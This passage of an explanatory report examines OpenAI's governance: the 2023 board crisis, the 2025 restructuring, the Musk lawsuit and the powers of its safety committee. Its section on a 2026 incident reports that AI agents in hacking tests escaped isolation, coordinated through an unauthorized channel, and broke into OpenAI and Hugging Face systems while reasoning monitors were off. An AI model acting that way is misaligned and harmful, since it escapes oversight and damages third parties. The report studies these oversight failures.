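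On Monday, November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and the total later passed 750. They told the directors that "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly said he regretted taking part in the firing.

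Employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending when the board fired Altman. The upheaval put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead the following February at the $80 billion valuation.

Shear, the board's own choice for chief executive, wrote that it had handled the removal "very badly" and promised an independent investigation within 30 days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he also threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing.

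The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. In messages to staff soon afterward, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

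### Formal power and practical leverage

| Actor | Formal power | Practical leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Control of the nonprofit and, through it, of the company; nobody could remove them | They could refuse to resign, but had little to offer staff or investors |
| Altman | One vote in six, and none after the firing | Staff loyalty, and an offer from Microsoft |
| Murati | Interim chief executive for two days, under the board | Standing with staff, and the first signature on their letter |
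| Employees | None over the board | A threat to leave together |
| Microsoft | Commercial contracts, but no board vote | Jobs for all staff, computing power and access to OpenAI's technology |
| Thrive and other investors | No board vote | Lobbying, and the prospect of withholding future money |

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably mattered more than anything else Microsoft did. It let hundreds of employees threaten to move as a group to a company that already had the computers they needed. Otherwise they would have had to find work separately or wait for Altman to build a new company, and some would surely have decided to stay.

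Nadella testified that Microsoft wanted to reassure its customers and to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. He also complained that the directors had not warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before firing Altman and could not explain themselves clearly afterward.

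Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about candidates, and he objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that the board was free to ignore this advice. Legally, it was, but the board had good reason to listen because Microsoft had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff.

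### Competing accounts of the cause

Early press reports often described the firing as a clash between directors who feared AI and a chief executive who wanted to sell it quickly. Fried and Reiter rely on several of these reports when they write that safety concerns were apparently at least part of the motive, though they concede that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. Later evidence gives more weight to the directors' loss of trust in him.

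In December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. It said that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale found that the old board had accurately described its reasons in its public statement and had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

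One limitation of the review is that the two directors who oversaw it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and they would have faced another crisis if it had found that he had to go. Still, the findings do not fully vindicate Altman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal, and the summary does not contradict the former directors' complaint about Altman's candor.

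At the trial, former director Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior by Altman related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). McCauley, also a former director, testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but needed management to keep the board informed. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra.

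Much of the directors' evidence came from Sutskever, who had written a 52-page memo at their request. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that this behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked several of its claims with the people involved.

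Murati's testimony partly supports the memo. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she called her concerns "completely management related", and she had been the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return.

One of the complaints about Altman's honesty involved a safety review. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review by the company's safety board. Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth, because Kwon, who headed the legal department, had given her a different account. Sutskever included the incident in the memo but admitted in the deposition that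 he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model.

Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty. The jury did not have to decide whether they were true, because Musk's claims concerned the use of charitable assets, not the merits of the firing. Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending their much-criticized decision to fire him. Sutskever had a reason to protect the company, since he still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, and this makes his testimony against its chief executive somewhat more credible.

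The evidence best supports the explanation the board gave on the first day, that the directors no longer believed what Altman told them. Safety was relevant because a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot know whether the company is following its own safety procedures. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, similarly said that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. But this does not show that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. Three years after the firing, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still describes the dynamics behind it as contested.

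### A weak structure or a badly prepared board

OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete control on paper and fired Altman lawfully, but its decision lasted less than a week. Many people concluded that the structure could not work. Fortune (2023) wrote that it "looks like the money won" and that the episode would take OpenAI further from its safety-first roots.

OpenAI's founders had protected the board from investors' votes, but Microsoft got what it wanted without a vote. The founders had also offered startup-style equity, so the employees the company most needed to keep had a large stake in its commercial success. After Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders still had a legal majority, with three of the four remaining seats, and could have stayed. But they would probably have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft employed its former workers and still had access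 to much of its technology.

The directors also made serious mistakes. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without fully investigating, warning important partners or letting Altman respond. They expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

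Their choice of Murati was particularly damaging. The directors needed an interim chief executive who would defend the decision to staff, and they had not made sure that she would. Toner testified that Murati never told her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. Toner said that Murati was watching which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". That may be a fair criticism of Murati, but the directors should have made sure of her support before Friday.

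The directors had reason to be secretive before the vote. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and a long inquiry would have given Altman time to rally support. Neither reason explains the board's silence afterward. The directors could have published two or three documented examples on Friday afternoon, or at least shown them to senior staff and Microsoft. They may have held back because of legal risk, but by Monday employees had a confident account from Altman's supporters and almost nothing from the board.

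Better preparation might have changed the result, because support for Altman was less solid than it appeared from the 700 signatures. Murati shared many of the directors' complaints. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. People like Campbell might have stayed for a credible new chief executive with a clear explanation. It is unclear how many there were, or whether they would have outweighed colleagues who were loyal to Altman or worried about their shares.

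The new board mostly addressed the procedural failures. In March 2024 it tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on mission and strategy. It also added three directors and returned Altman to the board. The hotline could give directors information that does not pass through the chief executive, which the old board badly needed. But employees could still leave together, and a large investor could still hire them.

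The board lost so quickly largely because of its own mistakes, but OpenAI's structure left it little room for error. A board that refused to release a profitable model might face a harder fight. Employees can accept the removal of a dishonest chief executive without expecting to lose money, but a long delay to a major product could reduce the value of their shares, however well the directors explained it.

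## OpenAI's change to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to end control of its business by the nonprofit that had fired him. Two state attorneys general resisted the plan, which led to a compromise in October 2025. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and a veto on safety matters. It gave up its right to all profits above investors' caps in exchange for about a quarter of the shares.

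### The first plan and its reversal

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes reports in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take equity worth billions. He reportedly received no equity in the end. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could go to court to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, because it was incorporated in Delaware and held its assets in California.

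Under the plan OpenAI published on December 27, a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed an ordinary corporate structure to raise enough capital. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence over the company, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled it.

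The campaign sent the attorneys general an open letter in April 2025, and former employees and a coalition of public advocates also objected. On May 5 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also made clear in the May announcement that it would remove the profit caps.

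Almost six more months of negotiation followed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), called this a "constructive dialogue". *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes the talks as acrimonious, and notes that the attorneys general wrote angrily to the board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion, the consumer group Public Citizen urged both states to reject the deal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had plainly operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. California and OpenAI nevertheless reached a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. On October 28, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI announced that the restructuring was complete.

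### Money that depended on the change

The clearest financial pressure came from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI, conditional on the restructuring, days before it closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* puts the amount at risk at $20 billion, with a year-end deadline for OpenAI.

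Some people also argued that investors who had already paid could demand their money back if OpenAI did not convert. The investment contracts are private, but a right to a refund would have been worth little to investors from the October 2024 round. They had bought in at a valuation of $157 billion, and by late 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, wrote that if those investors really wanted refunds, OpenAI should have been delighted to pay them. This argument is persuasive if the share price would have held up without the conversion. But part of the $500 billion probably reflected investors' confidence that OpenAI would convert, so a refund might have looked much better if the conversion had failed.

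Mowshowitz also distinguishes new investors from early ones. New investors might well have refused to buy shares with capped returns, but Microsoft and other early investors had already accepted caps, and OpenAI removed those too. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft could ask for something in return. According to Fortune, the 2019 partnership had given Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work and limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

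### What Microsoft gained and gave up

Microsoft exchanged its reported claim on about half of OpenAI's profits for ordinary shares worth roughly $135 billion, about 27% of the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The return on these shares is not capped.

Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft will reportedly keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verifies AGI.

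In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. It also agreed to let OpenAI develop some products with other companies and release the weights of certain models. Microsoft may now pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

The change to the contract's AGI terms matters most for the mission, because it removed one of the few powers the nonprofit could have used directly against Microsoft, its largest investor. Under the old contract, the nonprofit's board could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring AGI, and would then have been free to keep the technology off the market. Now an outside panel must confirm the declaration, and Microsoft keeps its access to the models either way.

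### The Foundation's powers

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them, as long as the Foundation holds this stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

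The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to

- change its corporate governance guidelines,
- change the part of its charter that states its mission,
- sell the company or its material assets,
- issue more Class N stock,
- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock, or
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

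The memorandum requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The memorandum does not let the attorney general veto these steps, but the notice gives the attorney general time to go to court and to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from its terms.

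The Foundation shares some of this control with other shareholders. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so removing a director without its support would have required the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacements. Shareholders are unlikely to take over the board this way, but the threat of removal could still make a director more attentive to their wishes.

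A more immediate problem is that the two boards are nearly identical. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), also joined the PBC's board. The restructuring agreements require that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. If the PBC's directors put profit ahead of the mission, it would mostly be up to the same people, as Foundation directors, to replace them.

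The Class N stock can protect the mission from investors, but Not For Private Gain adds that directors who are loyal mainly to the company could also use it to protect themselves from large shareholders. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

### A separate rule for safety decisions

On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors must do the three-way balancing ordinarily required of a PBC's directors. On "safety and security issues", they must consider only the mission and, under the memorandum, "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is in the PBC's charter and also covers decisions of the SSC, a Foundation committee that can halt a model's release.

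In the earlier example, a board has a model that might earn $1 billion in three months and might help someone attack a power grid. Directors of an ordinary PBC may count the $1 billion in favor of release, but OpenAI's directors may not if they treat the release as a safety issue. A stockholder who sues over a delay cannot object that the directors ignored profit, because the charter required them to.

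The rule does not determine which decision is right, though. A director could still argue that the model will help millions of people, that delay would let a less careful developer take the lead, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to do better safety research. All three arguments are about the mission, but the last makes money a factor again, and a court would find it hard to tell whether a director sincerely believed it.

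The public also does not know what the rule covers. Neither the memorandum nor Jennings's announcement defines "safety and security". For the details of the SSC's authority, the memorandum refers to a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. OpenAI had not published that document when Not For Private Gain called for its release. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, warned in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that OpenAI might classify pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain raises the same concern about lobbying. A decision to move computers from safety testing to a new product could greatly affect safety without coming before the SSC.

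### The old and new structures compared

| | Before October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit, through a management company it owned | The PBC's own board | The PBC's board, whose members the Foundation appoints and can remove |
| Mission and profit | Mission first in every decision | At best, a balance between them | Mission alone on safety and security, and a balance on everything else |
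| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | A stake of reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and outside Microsoft's license | No provision | No special power for the Foundation, and Microsoft's license includes it |
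| Attorneys general | Oversight of the whole business through the nonprofit | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversight of how the Foundation uses its powers, plus the restructuring agreements |

The restructuring kept one of OpenAI's earlier promises, but in a weaker form. In the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to use the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to legally bind the company.

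### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Taylor presented the restructuring as a large gain for the nonprofit. The nonprofit now had stock worth $130 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world, and it could spend money before AGI arrived instead of waiting for investors to reach their profit caps. It committed $25 billion to medical research and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and help society cope with them. Taylor argued that the company's success and the mission now support each other, because a more valuable company gives the nonprofit more to spend.

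Mowshowitz calls the same transaction a theft of more than $250 billion, and possibly more than $500 billion, from the public. The argument depends on OpenAI becoming extremely valuable. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps allowed investors about $272 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, and investors received their full $272 billion first, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the old terms. Its new 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out only $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the old terms and would receive $78 billion under the new ones. On these assumptions, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI pays out less than about $370 billion, and worse if it pays out more.

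This calculation is rough because it leaves out the nonprofit's small equity stake in the old company, the warrant and the effect of later share sales. Mowshowitz also thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and a higher one would raise the break-even point. The calculation still explains why both sides could sound confident. Taylor compared the new stake with the little the nonprofit already had, while Mowshowitz compared it with what the nonprofit would have received if OpenAI achieved its goal.

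OpenAI's best reply is that a company with capped returns might never have raised enough money to be worth $1 trillion. This is reasonable but hard to test, and it doesn't show that 26% was the right share. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction, but the announcement gives no figures from its work. California relied in part on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair. Outsiders cannot check the price without the exact caps and the terms of the warrant.

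The warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Starting from the 2025 valuation, a tenfold rise would make the company worth around $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, including when the SSC decides whether to release a model. The effect on any single release is probably small, because OpenAI says the payoff depends on the price at the end of the 15 years. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a steadier incentive, since they lose value whenever investors react badly to a delay.

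### Whether the nonprofit kept enough control

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings's main aims were to keep the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests and to keep the nonprofit in control. Judged by those aims, the agreements were a clear success compared with the December 2024 plan, which contained neither protection. Bonta also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. Several clauses at the start of the memorandum concern the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, so California also had its own interest in keeping the company.

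Critics of the price were less harsh about control. Mowshowitz thought the control provisions were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission. It asked for an independent chief executive for the Foundation. It also asked for full-time staff and outside experts to support the SSC, because part-time directors cannot supervise thousands of employees alone.

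Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors removed the chief executive. But the chief executive's return partly supports Weissman's point, because it left the company with directors who had little reason to try again.

The restructuring did little to reduce the pressures that defeated the old board, and employees now own shares with no cap on their value. The Foundation is also one step further from management, because it controls the PBC by appointing directors, who then appoint the chief executive. Mowshowitz would have preferred to let the Foundation hire and fire the chief executive itself. The Foundation did gain a narrower power that it can use without removing anyone.

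The attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit before 2025 but no regular contact with it. Under the memorandum, senior PBC executives must now be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its mission at least annually, which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires. If the SSC approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could argue that its members had breached their duty to the charity. This argument would require evidence of what the committee knew and why it acted, so Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to insist on written records made at the time.

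### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024, Musk sued in federal court to undo OpenAI's turn to profit. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, that is, of using donations for something other than their charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

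The jury heard three weeks of testimony and, on May 18, 2026, rejected the claims in less than two hours. It decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had to show that the alleged harm dated from before August 5, 2021 for the first claim and before August 5, 2022 for the second. OpenAI had publicly announced its capped-profit company in 2019, but Musk testified that he realized only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion, that OpenAI was no longer operating as a nonprofit. The jury did not accept this as the relevant date.

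The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim for breach of charitable trust (Local News Matters). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult and said substantial evidence supported the verdict (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the courts would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

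The verdict therefore leaves OpenAI's new structure in place without endorsing it. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and so created no charitable trust. They had also argued that OpenAI needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The jury ruled on neither argument. The verdict also does not stop the attorneys general from enforcing their agreements.

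### What a stock listing could change

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI because of its size and need for capital (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a listing. It said the listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

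In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He said that with so much happening in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business" or its shareholders (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Safety may have been a real reason, but probably not the only one. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay, partly because SpaceX's shares had fallen soon after its listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

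A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N stock, and the company would still need its approval for a sale or to issue most new shares with voting rights in director elections. A hostile bidder who bought every other share still could not choose the board, which largely removes the takeover threat that *Amoral Drift* describes in ordinary public companies.

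After a listing, however, stockholders could sue over the balancing duty much more easily. At a valuation of $852 billion, they must own about $17 billion of shares to sue, and after a listing they would need only $2 million. They could not fault the directors for ignoring profit in a safety decision, but they could argue that a costly decision was not really about safety. A judge might then have to define the term that the restructuring agreements left undefined. The prospectus would also have to describe OpenAI's share classes and might disclose the terms of the warrant.

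Issuing new shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage stake, which had fallen to about 22.5% by 2026. At that level, shareholders would need about 86% of the other shares to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, compared with 90% when the restructuring closed. If the stake fell to 10%, they would need 74%.

The Foundation might speed up this decline itself by selling shares. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock, and a listing would give it an easy way to sell some to pay for the $25 billion it has promised. With fewer shares, the Foundation would lose less money from halting a profitable model, but it would also have fewer votes to protect the directors who supported the halt.

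## How OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release, has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But OpenAI's most serious known safety failure, in the summer of 2026, happened during internal testing. Public evidence suggests that management, not the committee, ordered the pauses that followed.

### From the safety advisers to the committee

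OpenAI uses a policy it wrote, the *Preparedness Framework*, to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

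The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Stokel-Walker says the final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place. The SSC oversees these decisions, and under the restructuring agreements it can stop a release even if the framework's thresholds would permit it.

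It is unclear whether management needs the SSC's consent for each release or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters, but the contract that grants this right is not public. The difference matters most when the committee is short of information. If its consent is required, it can hold up a release by waiting for better evidence. Otherwise, the release goes ahead unless the committee objects with the evidence it has.

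The SSC began with much less authority. The board set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman had left by mid-September, when OpenAI made the committee an independent overseer, according to an article on thevergetoday. One of its early tasks was to review the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

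The current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. It replaced a version that OpenAI first published in December 2023, according to the company's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The new version no longer treated persuasion as a core danger or required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was pleased overall that it had updated the framework (Fortune, 2025).

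In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice. The company says the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. But the new policy has more legal force in California, where a developer that breaks the framework it adopted under the act faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

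Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the new policy a "watered-down version" of the old one. It points out that the new policy omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold, makes outside testing optional, and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to the public. This would make it harder for California to use the act to enforce OpenAI's stricter promises.

### Zico Kolter's testimony

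The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. On May 12, 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, which also delayed releases. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

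Kolter's testimony was under oath and more specific than anything OpenAI had published. But he had some reason to present his committee as effective, because the trial concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

The length of the delays matters too. If a model is expected to earn $1 billion in its first three months, a two-week delay postpones about $150 million in sales. Management might accept that without complaint, especially if no competitor is about to launch a similar model. A six-month delay would be a much harder test of whether management respects the committee. The lack of pushback so far could mean that it does, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

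The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If managers know that the SSC will not finish its review until it has the data it wants, they have a reason to run the tests early and properly. This influence depends on decisions reaching the committee and on its members knowing what to ask.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

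About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorized way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several private collections of code.

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs well before this. Not For Private Gain draws on OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports for the following sequence:

- The agents began exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board on May 12. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
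- On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.
- Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16.
- OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to July 20. OpenAI had not been running its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. It had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and models its staff were using, which it considered riskier.

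After the attack, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The public still does not know when the committee was first told about the agents, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume testing on July 7. The committee may have learned of the message board in May, or of the whole problem only in July.

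If the committee knew about the earlier escapes and let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. It seems more likely that the committee did not know, because the staff closest to the problem had decided on June 27 that they did not need to stop the tests, and so would have had little reason to alert part-time directors. OpenAI's previous board had a similar problem getting information.

The timing of the SSC's review adds to this difficulty. The committee conducts its final review shortly before a release, but these models caused the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee's formal authority also covers model development, so it could probably have required OpenAI to stop the tests, but in practice someone would have had to raise the issue with it. The Preparedness Framework did not ensure that anyone would, because its strict rules on development apply only to models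 at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that it casts doubt on whether the PBC's directors are considering only the mission in safety decisions. It acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, but calls OpenAI's case the most serious. The evidence of carelessness is strong. There is much less evidence of motive, and nothing public shows that anyone kept the tests running to protect shareholders' returns. A director who considers only the mission can still oversee safety badly, which would raise a question about the duty of care rather than about a conflict between the mission and profit.

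A later decision may involve such a conflict more directly. The review cites press reports that Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing to release, used a technique that made it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the reports are accurate, the SSC should have examined the choice, but no public record shows whether it did.

### Who ordered the 2026 pauses

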